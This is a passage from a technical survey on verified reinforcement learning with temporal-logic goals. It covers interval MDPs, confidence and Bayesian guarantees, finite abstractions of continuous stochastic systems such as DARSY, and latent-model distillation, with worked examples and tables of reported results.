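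Robust value iteration repeats this update for all states. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that PRISM and Storm both implement it. If the program evaluates a fixed policy and gives states outside the goal an initial value of 0, every round produces a valid lower bound, so stopping early gives a weaker guarantee that still holds.

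The update picks the worst distribution separately for each state and action, and it may pick a different one at each visit, whereas the real environment has fixed probabilities. Suilen and colleagues report that allowing changes between visits makes no difference for expected rewards, and they cite a similar result for reachability in interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs without choices. Treating the states and actions as independent can make the resulting bound lower than necessary, though it is still valid. In a product MDP, for example, the same transition of the environment may appear once for each automaton state, and the update may give each copy a different probability.

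### What the data guarantee in the two-room example

Suppose the robot has made 500 fast moves and 500 slow moves in the rooms without falling into the trap. The slip probability of each action is then between 0 and about 0.006 at 95 percent confidence. In the worst case it is about 0.006 for both actions, so the robot eventually falls into the trap whatever it does. The worst-case probability of satisfying "GF a and GF b" is therefore 0 for every policy.

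Observing more safe moves doesn't change this, because the upper end of the interval never reaches 0. The same intervals are useful when the goal has a deadline. The worst-case probability of staying out of the trap for 100 moves is about 0.55 after 500 observed safe moves and 0.94 after 5,000.

If the designer knows the graph, and "slow" has no arrow to the trap, the two rooms with the action "slow" form an accepting end component in every model that fits the data. "Always slow" succeeds whenever the robot gets into room a, so its guarantee is the lower end of the interval for the probability of entering that room. The table uses Hoeffding's inequality for that interval, and in the last two rows the whole risk of 0.05 is assigned to it.

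| What the designer knows about "slow" | Successful entries | Slow moves without a slip | Guarantee for "always slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing beyond the data | 450 of 500 | 500 | 0 |
| nothing beyond the data | 45,000 of 50,000 | 500 million | 0 |
| no arrow to the trap | 450 of 500 | 500 | 0.84 |
| no arrow to the trap | 45,000 of 50,000 | 500 | 0.89 |

The probability that "slow" changes rooms doesn't affect the guarantee, which would still be 0.84 if the interval for that probability ran from 0.01 to 0.99. Knowing that a single arrow is missing helps more here than 500 million observations. The exact probabilities matter only for the first step. A valid p_min would also help, because it lets the learner rule out the arrow after enough safe moves.

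Schnitzer and colleagues explain that intervals containing both 0 and positive numbers cause this difficulty for temporal logic in general, because the worst case may change the graph. Robust value iteration can handle such intervals directly for reachability goals. For other formulas, researchers often assume they know which next states are possible, which lets them replace a lower bound of 0 with a small positive ε.

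If ε is too large, the guarantee can be false. Suppose the designer knows that pushing the jammed door can lead to the goal or the trap, and the data put each probability between 0 and 0.006. With ε = 0.0001, the worst-case probability of reaching the goal is 0.0001/0.0061, or about 0.016. If the true probabilities are 0.000001 for the goal and 0.006 for the trap, the robot succeeds with probability of only about 0.00017, so the guarantee of 0.016 is false. Setting ε to a valid p_min avoids this error.

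### Tighter bounds from shared causes

Separate intervals ignore the fact that many transition probabilities may depend on the same few causes. In an example by Schnitzer and colleagues, a controller communicates with a Mars rover through two unreliable satellite channels. A message arrives with probability

v1 · θ1 + v2 · θ2.

The designer knows the weights v1 and v2 for every position of the rover, but not the reliabilities θ1 and θ2. Each interval from the data limits the weighted sum of the reliabilities, and the method keeps only the pairs (θ1, θ2) that satisfy all these limits.

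For instance, suppose the estimated intervals are 0.85 to 0.95 for θ1 and 0.60 to 0.70 for θ2. At a position where both weights equal 0.5, a message then arrives with probability between 0.725 and 0.825. The designer knows this even if the rover has never visited that position, whereas an interval estimated from that position alone would run from 0 to 1.

Finding the exact worst case over shared parameters is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues offer several approximations. These only enlarge the set of models, which keeps the bound valid. The one they recommend computes the smallest and largest value each transition probability can take under all the limits, and uses these as the ends of ordinary intervals.

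They tested it in PRISM with 100,000 simulated runs per model and a confidence of 99.9 percent. The table shows the bounds on the satisfaction probability of a policy that is optimal in the true model, for the smallest and largest versions of two models:

| Model | States | Separate intervals | Intervals from shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft | 5,463 | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
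| aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Mars rover | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |

Both methods used the same data, and the one with separate intervals already pooled the counts of transitions with identical formulas, so the improvement comes from knowing how the remaining formulas are related. For the largest rover model, the calculation took 2,306 seconds instead of 2,169.

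In a second experiment, the learner collected its own data. It explored with the policy that looked best under the most favourable model in the set, as Majumdar and colleagues do, and updated the set whenever the number of samples for some state and action doubled. At the end, it returned the policy with the best worst-case value. The tightest approximation reached the same guarantee with up to about ten times fewer runs than separate intervals.

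The designer has to know the formula for every transition, even though the models in the table have only six unknown parameters each. If the formulas are wrong, there may be no parameter values that satisfy all the limits. With correct formulas this happens with probability at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat it as evidence against the assumed model. But some parameter values can satisfy the limits even when the formulas are wrong, and the designer then gets a narrow, false interval without a warning.

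### How the intervals can mislead

The confidence level depends on independent samples from fixed probabilities. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in five, and "fast" slips with probability 0.05 on wet days and never on dry days, so its long-run slip rate is 0.01. If the designer makes all 500 test moves on a single day, that day is dry with probability 0.8. On a dry day the interval runs from 0 to 0.006 and misses the true rate. The nominal 95 percent interval therefore contains the true rate with probability at most 20 percent.

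Checking the data repeatedly causes a different problem. A designer who recomputes a 95 percent interval after every sample, and stops once its lower end is above some target, has many opportunities to stop on a result that is favourable by chance. If sampling continues indefinitely, then with probability 1 at least one interval will exclude the true value. Ashok and colleagues prevent this by dividing the risk of error among the checks. Another remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the chosen confidence, however long sampling continues. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is about this approach.

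Intervals that leave out unseen next states are more dangerous for LTL goals. A common textbook interval for a frequency f after n samples is

f ± 1.96 · √(f(1 − f)/n).

If the robot never slips in 500 fast moves, f = 0 and the interval contains only 0. A program that creates intervals only for transitions that occurred in the data also rules out a slip. The worst case then includes no slip, so the program assigns "always fast" a guarantee of 0.84 when its true satisfaction probability is 0. With a slip probability of p = 0.001, 61 percent of samples of 500 fast moves would contain no slip.

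### What a posterior guarantee means

A Bayesian learner starts with a belief about the transition probabilities, called the prior, and updates it with data to get the posterior. If an action has finitely many possible next states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution. It works like a set of counts from imaginary earlier observations, to which the learner adds the real counts.

A posterior guarantee has the form

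Pr(V(π) ≥ v | data) ≥ 1 − δ.

A posterior guarantee takes the data as fixed and the environment as uncertain, whereas a PAC guarantee must hold in every fixed environment, with the data random. A posterior guarantee with δ = 0.05 is correct 95 percent of the time on average over environments drawn from the prior, but it may nearly always be wrong in a particular environment.

If the designer knows the graph, the two approaches can give almost the same number. With a uniform prior on the probability of entering room a, the central 95 percent of the posterior after 450 successes in 500 attempts starts at about 0.87, like the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the graph is unknown, the result depends heavily on the prior. After 500 fast moves without a slip, three priors lead to very different beliefs:

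| Prior for the slip probability p | Posterior probability that "fast" never slips |
|---|---|
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| probability 1/2 for p = 0, otherwise uniform | 0.998 |
| probability 1/2 for p = 0 and 1/2 for p = 0.001 | 0.62 |

The uniform prior gives probability 0 to the exact value p = 0, and no amount of data can change that. A Dirichlet prior that counts the trap among the possible next states of "slow" likewise gives probability 0 to the case where "slow" cannot lead to the trap. The learner is then certain that every policy eventually ends in the trap, which agrees with the worst-case calculation.

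The prior in the second row leads to near-certainty because it makes very small slip probabilities unlikely. If the true value is p = 0.0001, 500 moves pass without a slip in 95 percent of training runs, and in each of those runs the learner assigns 99.8 percent probability to a false conclusion. A Bayesian can make a finite-sample statement about infinite behaviour because the prior supplies information that the data lack. A prior also requires more from the designer than p_min does, since the designer has to say how likely each possible value of p is.

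### Planning with a belief about the environment

In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jonathan Hau and Alessandro Abate use a Bayesian model to choose actions during learning. The planner's state combines the state of the environment, the state of a limit-deterministic automaton, and the current belief about the transition probabilities. Including the belief lets the planner value an action for what the robot would learn from it.

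The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search because there are too many possible beliefs to compute an exact optimum. Before each move, it simulates many futures. For each simulation, it draws one transition function from the belief, follows promising or rarely tried actions, and updates the simulated belief and automaton state along the way. If the automaton can no longer accept, the simulation ends with value 0. After the simulations, the robot takes the action with the best estimated value, observes the real outcome and updates its belief.

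Hau and Abate compared this method with a model-free method that Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate published in 2023. In a 10 × 10 grid with slippery movement, they measured the average percentage of test runs that satisfied the formula. For the recurring task they counted completed rounds instead.

| Task | Bayesian planner | Model-free method | Training episodes, Bayesian / model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
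| reach one target | 99.33% | 98.11% | 200 / 200 |
| reach two targets in order, avoiding a region | 99.41% | 96.78% | 75 / 125 |
| reach three targets in order | 99.81% | 99.50% | 75 / 125 |
| visit two targets again and again | 4.54 rounds | 3.94 rounds | 300 / 400 |

The planner needed fewer episodes in three of the four tasks, but the final success rates differed little. The number of completed rounds measures how quickly the robot moves between the targets, but gives little information about the probability that it will return to them forever. When Hau and Abate left the automaton state out of the search, the success rate for three targets fell from 99.81 to 7.84 percent. The search evidently needs the automaton state's record of how much of the task the robot has completed.

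They also tested a cautious version, in which the robot takes the second-best action if the model gives the chosen action too high a probability of entering a forbidden region at the next step. Over 40 training episodes, this lowered the average number of violations from 21.51 to 18.67. The difference is only about as large as the reported spread of each result, roughly 2.6.

Hau and Abate write that their reward function automatically guarantees the maximal satisfaction probability, but they do not prove it. They use discounted rewards for visiting accepting sets, much like the scheme of Hasanbeig and colleagues. The left-or-right example shows that the wrong policy may earn the highest reward under that scheme. Hau and Abate also give no posterior lower bound on the learned policy's satisfaction probability. In a finite environment, they could estimate one by drawing many transition functions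 from the final belief, computing the policy's satisfaction probability in each, and reporting the value that 95 percent of these probabilities exceed.

For continuous states, where individual transitions can't be counted, several neural networks are trained as candidate models of the environment. The belief assigns each candidate a probability, initially equal, and shifts toward those that best predict the observed transitions. If none is accurate, the learner may still become almost certain of one of them, and a posterior guarantee based on that belief would apply to the network rather than the environment.

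## Replacing a continuous system by a finite abstraction

The methods described so far work on MDPs with finitely many states. The state of a real robot or vehicle includes its position, heading and speed. These are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states and no table can list the transition probabilities. The usual description is an equation,

x' = f(x, u, w),

where x is the current state, u is the control input, w is random noise such as wind or wheel slip, and x' is the next state. The function f is called the dynamics. Together, f and the distribution of w determine how likely the robot is to land in any given region, although the probability of hitting one exact point is usually 0.

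An abstraction divides the state space into finitely many cells and treats each cell as one state. Cell borders must follow the borders of the regions in the formula, so that no cell lies partly inside the goal or partly inside an obstacle. Everything outside the grid becomes one extra state, which most tools count as failure. The robot follows the resulting policy as before, using its current cell in place of its exact state.

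### A range of probabilities for each cell

Consider a system with one dimension and no inputs,

x' = 0.5x + w,

where w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. From a point x, it lands in the cell [0, 1) with probability

Φ(2 − x) − Φ(−x),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. From x = 0 this is 0.477, and it rises to 0.683 as x approaches 1. There is no single probability of staying in the cell, because the answer depends on where in the cell the system starts.

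The abstraction keeps the whole range of probabilities, from 0.477 to 0.683, so the result is an interval MDP, which the same robust Bellman update solves. The intervals from test data reflected uncertainty about a fixed probability, and more data made them narrower. Here the designer knows the system perfectly, and the interval arises because one cell merges points with different transition probabilities. Only smaller cells make it narrower. Splitting the cell [0, 1) in half, for example, gives a probability of landing in [0, 1) between 0.477 and 0.625 from [0, 0.5), and between 0.625 and 0.683 from [0.5, 1).

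### Why the bounds hold for the original system

The worst-case value of an interval MDP is the satisfaction probability when an adversary picks the worst distribution within the intervals at every step. Wherever the real system is in its cell, its true distribution over the next cells lies within the intervals, so an adversary could reproduce the real system by picking that distribution at every step. Picking the worst distribution instead cannot give a higher satisfaction probability, so the worst-case value is a lower bound for the real system under the same policy.

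The adversary's freedom to choose differently at each visit matters here because, in a continuous system, two visits to the same cell usually start from different points and so have different transition probabilities. This freedom was unnecessary in a finite MDP with unknown but fixed probabilities.

Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, state this argument as a probabilistic simulation relation between each point and its cell. A point and its cell must have the same label. For every action of the abstraction, there must also be a control input for the real system and a distribution within the intervals such that the next point and the next cell are again related with probability 1. Any policy for the abstraction then performs at least as well on the real system as its worst-case value in the abstraction.

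### How the gap grows over ten steps

Suppose the system starts at x = 0 and has to stay in [0, 1) for ten steps. The true probability is about 0.0043. With one cell, the lower bound is 0.477^10 ≈ 0.0006 and the upper bound is 0.683^10 ≈ 0.022.

| Abstraction of [0, 1) | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| one cell, one step | 0.477 | 0.683 | 1.4 |
| one cell, ten steps | 0.0006 | 0.022 | 36 |
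| two half-cells, ten steps | 0.0014 | 0.013 | 9 |

The lower bound for one cell assumes that the system starts every step at x = 0, the worst point of the cell. The noise actually spreads the state over the cell. With two half-cells, the abstraction records which half the system is in, so the adversary has less freedom.

### A single probability with a stated error

The older approach keeps an ordinary MDP. It uses the transition probabilities of one point in each cell for the whole cell, and bounds the resulting error separately. If x = 0.5 represents the cell [0, 1), the probability of staying in the cell is 0.625, which differs from the true probability at any other point in the cell by at most 0.15.

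An approximate simulation relation bounds how such an error grows over time. It compares the real system and the abstraction as they run side by side, with their random outcomes drawn jointly so that they agree as often as possible. If the two stay related at each step with probability at least 1 − δ, they are still related after T steps with probability at least 1 − Tδ. The probability of satisfying a goal with deadline T then differs by at most Tδ between the two models.

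For one cell and ten steps, this bound is about 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 requires an error of at most 0.005 per step, which takes about 40 cells per unit of length. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, it would take 4,000 cells per unit of length. *IMPaCT* (2024), which describes a tool for building interval MDPs in parallel, gives the error bound's unlimited growth with the number of steps as the reason for using intervals.

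The relation may also allow a distance ε between the two systems. The designer then shrinks the goal by ε and enlarges the obstacles by ε, so that the real system succeeds whenever the abstraction does. This kind of error need not accumulate. Suppose that the abstraction of x' = 0.5x + w receives the same noise as the real system and then rounds its position to the centre of a cell of width h. Rounding adds at most h/2 to the distance between the two, while the factor 0.5 halves the distance from the step before. The distance therefore never exceeds

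h/2 + h/4 + h/8 + ... = h.

If the noise is bounded, finitely many cells are enough and this holds forever. With a factor of 1.1 instead of 0.5, small differences would grow at every step and the argument would fail. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) also uses stability, but to obtain abstractions with smaller graphs.

### How the number of cells grows with dimension

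Halving the cells' sides along every dimension of the state doubles the number of cells if the state has one dimension and multiplies it by 2^6 = 64 if it has six. The state of a robot moving on a plane has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. With 30 cells along each axis, the grid has 810,000 cells. A six-dimensional grid would have 729 million, and halving the sides would raise this to about 47 billion.

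The number of intervals grows even faster, because each one belongs to a pair of cells. With κ cells along each of n axes and |A| actions, an interval MDP may need up to

2κ^(2n) · |A|

numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each pair of cells and each action. For the robot on the plane with 9 actions, this is about 12 trillion.

Nazeri and colleagues reduce it by storing the probabilities for each axis separately. If the noise on one axis is independent of the noise on the others, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of the probabilities for its sides. The abstraction then needs only

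2n · κ^(n+1) · |A|

numbers, or about 1.7 billion for the same robot. The saving in practice was smaller, because programs don't store transitions between cells that are too far apart. Nazeri and colleagues report about 3.4 gigabytes for their method, compared with 80 gigabytes for an ordinary interval MDP.

The independence assumption is restrictive. If each coordinate of a robot lands in a safe range with probability 0.5, both do with probability 0.25 when the noise is independent. A gust of wind that pushes the robot along both axes could make this probability 0.5 or 0.

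### When smaller cells don't tighten the bounds

The range from 0.477 to 0.683 was easy to compute because the noise was Gaussian and added to the state. For more complicated dynamics, tools usually also divide the noise into pieces and compute the set of points the system could reach from a given cell with a given piece of noise. The piece's probability counts toward the lower bound on the probability of moving to a next cell if the reachable set lies wholly inside that cell, and toward the upper bound if the set touches it.

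Smaller cells may not tighten the bounds with this method. If every cell and every piece of noise in the example has width h, and we cut off the far tails of the Gaussian, then one piece of noise leads from a cell to a stretch of width 0.5h + h = 1.5h. This stretch never fits inside a cell, however small h is, so every lower bound is 0. It touches two cells and counts in full toward the upper bound of both, so the upper bounds are about twice the true probabilities.

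A system near x = 0 lands outside [0, 1) with probability 0.523, so the upper bounds of the cells outside add up to about 1.05. Because this sum is more than 1, the adversary can put the entire distribution on those cells. The guaranteed probability of landing in [0, 1) is then 0 however small h is, although the true probability is 0.477.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, prove that refinement works if the sets of allowed distributions shrink to single distributions as the cells shrink. The distance between two distributions is measured by how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Interval MDPs built from reachable sets have no such guarantee.

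Set-valued MDPs satisfy the condition. For each piece of noise, they record its probability and the set of cells it may lead to. In the example, the adversary can move each piece's probability only between two neighbouring cells, so the guaranteed probability of landing in [0, 1) approaches 0.477 as h shrinks. For any formula with a deadline and any tolerance, refining a set-valued MDP eventually produces a policy within that tolerance of the optimum. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded and that the designer knows the dynamics and the noise distribution.

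Another remedy is the two-layer interval MDP from *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), which groups neighbouring cells into blocks and adds an interval for the probability of landing anywhere in each block. If the cells in [0, 1) form a block, nearly every stretch that starts in the block also ends in it, so the block's lower bound is close to 0.477 and the adversary can no longer move all the probability outside.

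### Learning on the cells as if they were states

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can run Q-learning on the cells and ignore the ranges. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) does this for signal temporal logic, whose formulas contain explicit time limits and bounds on physical quantities. The learner's state is the sequence of the last few cells, which is enough to check the time-limited part of the formula.

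They prove that the Q-values converge in the limit, but assume that the partitioned system is an MDP, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The one-dimensional system violates this assumption if the state is only the current cell. When the system enters [0, 1) from x = 3, it usually lands near the upper end and stays in the cell for another step with probability about 0.66. When it enters from x = −3, it lands near 0 and stays with probability about 0.52. Including more of the earlier cells in the state reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Q-learning on the cells would settle on an average that depends on how the system tends to enter each cell, and this average may change with the policy.

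Jones and colleagues trained a simulated robot to enter a blue and a green region every 4 time units. They compared maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula with maximizing its robustness, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. After 1,200 training episodes, the policy trained for probability never satisfied the formula, and the one trained for robustness always did. They explain that a near miss gets no reward under the probability objective, so the learner searches almost at random until it first succeeds. Their theorem guarantees the best probability only after infinitely many episodes.

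### Known dynamics and samples of the noise

Engineers often know the dynamics from mechanics but not the distribution of the noise. If they can record noise values, they can replay each one from every cell with every input, and so use one set of samples for the whole abstraction.

In the one-dimensional case, a noise value w moves the cell [0, 1) to the stretch [w, w + 0.5). The stretch lies inside [0, 1) if w is between 0 and 0.5, which happens with probability 0.341, and touches [0, 1) with probability 0.819. Even with unlimited samples, this method therefore gives the interval from 0.341 to 0.819. This interval is wider than the exact range because a noise value counts toward the lower bound only if it keeps every point of the cell inside [0, 1).

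The intervals need a statistical margin because the number of samples is finite. The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with random constraints, provides one. Suppose the designer fits a region to the samples and discards a few that would make it too large. The theory bounds the probability that a new sample falls outside the region, using only the number of samples and the number discarded. The bound holds for any noise distribution, with a confidence that the designer chooses.

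*Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) uses this theory together with a known model of the dynamics. The stability-based framework does the same for linear systems. Its PAC-type guarantee is that the intervals contain the true probabilities with the chosen confidence.

### Gaussian-process models

If the dynamics are unknown too, the designer can estimate them from data, for example with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction at every point, along with a measure of uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. Suppose we are 99 percent confident that the true average next position is within 0.1 of 0.5x everywhere in the cell [0, 1). The average then lies between −0.1 and 0.6, and if we know the noise distribution, the probability of staying in the cell lies between 0.407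 and 0.683.

The confidence depends on the assumptions behind it. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are related, and the kernel's settings determine how fast the uncertainty grows between data points. Nazeri and colleagues point out that valid bounds are hard to obtain when those settings are unknown. If the real function is less smooth than the kernel implies, the band may be narrow exactly where the prediction is wrong.

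### A simulator and a Lipschitz constant

More recent methods need neither a model of the dynamics nor a noise distribution. They assume a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast two nearby states can move apart. With the same input and the same noise,

|f(x1, u, w) − f(x2, u, w)| ≤ L · |x1 − x2|.

In the one-dimensional system, L = 0.5. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, showed how to build an interval MDP from observed transitions and an upper bound on L. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, turned the method into a software tool, also called DARSY, which works as follows:

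1. For each cell and input, DARSY simulates many transitions from the centre of the cell.
2. Around each observed next state, it draws a box that must contain the next state of every other point in the cell under the same noise. The size of the box is L times the largest distance from the centre.
3. It counts how many boxes lie inside each possible next cell and how many touch it. The first count gives a lower bound on the transition probability and the second an upper bound, each with a Clopper–Pearson margin.
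4. It divides the total risk of error among all intervals, combines the interval MDP with an automaton for the formula, and computes the policy with the best worst-case value.

The policy's true satisfaction probability is then at least this value, with the chosen confidence. DARSY has no access to the noise values and uses only the fact that some noise value produced each observation.

The table shows the probability of staying in [0, 1) in the one-dimensional system, calculated for different states of knowledge. The last row assumes typical counts and a risk of 0.01 for each interval.

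| What the designer knows | From [0, 1) | From [0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| dynamics and noise distribution | 0.477 to 0.683 | 0.477 to 0.625 |
| L = 0.5, unlimited samples | 0.341 to 0.819 | 0.433 to 0.669 |
| L ≤ 1, unlimited samples | 0 to 0.927 | 0.296 to 0.761 |
| L = 0.5, 1,000 samples | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.39 to 0.71 |

Overestimating L widens the intervals but keeps them valid, while underestimating it makes the guarantee false. If the designer claims L = 0.25, the boxes are half as wide as they should be, and with unlimited samples the interval from [0, 1) runs from 0.493 to 0.733. The true probability from x = 0 is 0.477, which is outside that interval, and collecting more samples would only make the designer more confident in the wrong result.

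### The largest systems so far

Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on ten simulated systems with a confidence of 99.9 percent. Nazeri and colleagues tested their method for independent noise on five, with a confidence of 95 percent. The first three rows of the table come from DARSY with ordinary interval MDPs, and the last from Nazeri and colleagues. The guarantee is the lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

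| System | Dimensions | Cells | Samples per cell and input | Guarantee | Time to build the abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car driving out of a valley | 2 | 250,500 | 1,000 | 0.055 | 28 s |
| | | | 100,000 | 0.974 | 17 min |
| steered vehicle avoiding obstacles | 3 | 127,500 | 1,000 | 0.356 | 48 s |
| | | | 100,000 | 0.991 | 55 min |
| temperature control | 4 | 20,736 | 1,000 | 0.617 | 19 s |
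| | | | 100,000 | 0.995 | 23 min |
| robot on a plane | 4 | 810,000 | 1,000 | 0.502 | 5.5 min |
| | | | 25,000 | 0.868 | 2.3 h |

The car's task takes many steps, over which small errors can accumulate. With 1,000 samples per cell and input, the guarantee was only 0.055, yet the policy succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs. The policy was already good at that point, and the additional samples mainly raised the guarantee.

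Two-layer interval MDPs improved most guarantees by no more than a few percentage points, but the gains were large in two difficult cases. In a one-dimensional temperature model, the guarantee rose from 0 to 0.738 with 100,000 samples per cell and input. For a pendulum with Gaussian noise, it rose from 0.622 to 0.743.

Nazeri and colleagues write that data-driven abstraction could not previously handle a four-dimensional system. The temperature model also has four dimensions, and DARSY handled it without assuming independent noise, though with 12 cells per axis instead of 30. The number of dimensions alone is a poor measure of progress, since a robot that has to stop at a precise spot needs a finer grid than a slow temperature model with the same number of dimensions.

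These methods depend on simulators because they need so many samples. For the car, 100,000 samples for each of 250,500 cells and 3 inputs come to about 75 billion transitions. A real car making ten transitions per second would need more than 200 years, even if someone could place it at the centre of every cell. Badings and colleagues note that the theory also works with a fixed set of recorded data, but each cell and input would still need enough samples. A guarantee from simulated data applies to the simulator, so it doesn't cover icy roads if the simulator doesn't include them.

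### Goals without a deadline

DARSY accepts formulas that a finite run can prove true, such as "F goal", and safety with a deadline. It doesn't accept the two-room formula "GF a and GF b", partly because, as in the two-room example, no amount of data brings an interval's upper end down to 0. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the worst case in their abstraction therefore allows a transition from any cell to any other, which makes the guarantee trivial for some formulas about infinite runs.

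In the four-dimensional temperature model, for example, dividing a total risk of 0.001 among about 430 million intervals gives each a risk of about 2 × 10^−12. If none of 100,000 samples leaves the cells that DARSY expects the system to reach, the upper bound on the probability of leaving them is still about 0.0003 per step. This allows a guarantee of about 0.97 for 100 steps, but only 0 for an infinite run.

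Merging points into grid cells can reduce an infinite-horizon guarantee to 0 even if the designer knows every probability. The system x' = 0.5x + w, where w is Gaussian noise, returns to [0, 1) infinitely often with probability 1, because the factor 0.5 always pulls it back towards 0. If the grid covers −5 to 5, the noise pushes the system off it about once in 10^17 steps, which is certain to happen in an infinite run. If the abstraction counts leaving the grid as failure, the guaranteed probability of returning to [0, 1) infinitely often is therefore 0.

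Treating the outside as an ordinary cell doesn't help. From x = 1,000,000, the system is almost certain to be above 5 after the next step, so the upper bound on the probability of staying outside is 1. The adversary can therefore keep the system there forever, even though x actually halves at every step and the system returns within about 20 steps. To recover the guarantee, the designer must prove separately that large values shrink, because the intervals don't include that information.

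### Does abstraction remove the need for transition probabilities?

Abstraction replaces exact transition probabilities with bounds on them, and these bounds depend on another assumption about the system. Which assumption the designer has to make depends on the method:

| Method | What the designer must know | What the data supply |
|---|---|---|
| exact ranges for each cell | dynamics and noise distribution | nothing |
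| noise samples with scenario bounds | dynamics | noise distribution |
| Gaussian process | a valid kernel and limits on the noise | dynamics |
| DARSY | an upper bound on L | dynamics and noise together |
| separate probabilities for each axis | an upper bound on L for each coordinate, and independent noise | dynamics and noise together |

Knowing one valid number L takes far less information than knowing millions of probabilities. Badings and colleagues suggest obtaining L from expert knowledge or from worst-case reasoning about a model with unknown parameters. They add that estimating L from observations alone requires further smoothness assumptions. In their experiments, they could supply L because they had written the dynamics.

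Some physical systems have no finite L. For example, two robots driving along the top of a staircase a millimetre apart can end up metres apart if a wheel of only one goes over the edge. Data from the middle of the landing would not reveal this.

A Lipschitz constant also can't replace p_min for goals without a deadline, as the hallway with two buttons from the impossibility proof shows. If the trap is at −1, the hallway at 0 and the goal at 1, then any two of these points are at least 1 apart and any two next states are at most 2 apart. L = 2 is therefore valid for both arrangements of the buttons, however rarely the buttons work. We can extend the dynamics to the points in between by linear interpolation without exceeding L = 2. Knowing L doesn't help the learner tell the two arrangements apart, so the proof still applies. This impossibility result doesn't affect DARSY, which promises only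 a valid lower bound.

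## Abstraction in deep reinforcement learning: learned models and subtasks

For an observation of eight numbers, a grid with 30 cells along each axis would have about 656 billion cells, and a camera image consists of thousands of numbers. Deep RL avoids the grid by training a neural network that maps observations directly to actions. But a model checker needs a finite list of states, which neither the network nor its environment provides. Manganaris and colleagues add that policies trained this way are hard to interpret and often fail in situations unlike their training data.

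One remedy is to train a second neural network to learn a small abstract model, then check the formula on that model. Another is to divide the formula into short tasks, train one policy for each, and calculate the overall probability of success from the tasks' individual probabilities.

### A small model learned from data

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a policy, which can come from any deep RL method. They run it and use the data to train an encoder, a neural network that turns each observation into a short string of bits, called a latent state. Another network learns the probability of moving from one latent state to another under each action, which gives a latent MDP. With 9 bits, this MDP has 512 states, few enough for an ordinary model checker.

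The method also trains a latent policy, which imitates the original one but takes only the latent state as input. To act, the robot encodes its observation as a latent state, uses the latent policy to select an action, and carries it out. Any guarantee applies to the latent policy, not to the original network.

The encoder copies the labels of the real state, such as "goal" or "trap", into some of the bits, so a formula is evaluated on the same labels in both models. This assumes the labels are right. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do It for HER* that designers usually write the labelling function by hand and that it is prone to errors. If the function misses one kind of trap, the latent model will treat that kind as harmless.

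Training aims for a latent state that contains enough information to reconstruct the observation and a latent model that predicts the next latent state well. Prediction alone would not be enough, because an encoder that gives nearly all observations the same string makes the next string easy to predict. This failure, called posterior collapse, occurred in an exercise where a cart balances a pole, when one version of the encoder used only two latent states. Delgrange and colleagues prevented it by initially encouraging the encoder to use all strings and replaying transitions from rarely used latent states more often.

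In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) replaced this training method with one that avoids the collapse and is up to ten times faster. The new method directly minimises the prediction error that appears in the guarantee, whereas the earlier one minimised a related quantity.

The newer method's model also predicts the bits of the next state's code one after another, each depending on those before it, so it can represent the true distribution. The earlier model predicted each bit independently, which can give whole codes the wrong probabilities. Suppose a state coded 000 leads to the goal, coded 100, with probability 1/2, and to two unsafe states, coded 010 and 011, with probability 1/4 each. The three bits are then 1 with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. A model that draws them independently with these probabilities produces the goal's code with probability only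 1/2 · 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/16. It also produces codes that belong to no state, such as 110, with a total probability of 3/8.

### How the error bound works

The guarantee applies to discounted probabilities. A run counts as γ^t if the robot reaches the goal at step t, and as 0 if it never does. The value of a state is the average of this number over all runs from that state.

The transition loss L measures how far the latent model's predictions are from the true distribution over the next latent state. For each state and action, the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of latent states. For example, if the true probabilities of two latent states are 0.9 and 0.1, and the model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, the error is 0.1. L is the average error over the states and actions that occur when the latent policy runs in the real environment for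 a long time.

Let D be the average difference between the real and the latent value over the same states. After one step, a wrong prediction changes the value by at most L on average, because all values lie between 0 and 1. The values of the next states may themselves be wrong, by D on average, since the next states follow the same long-run distribution. Both errors are discounted by γ, so D ≤ γ(L + D), which gives

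D ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

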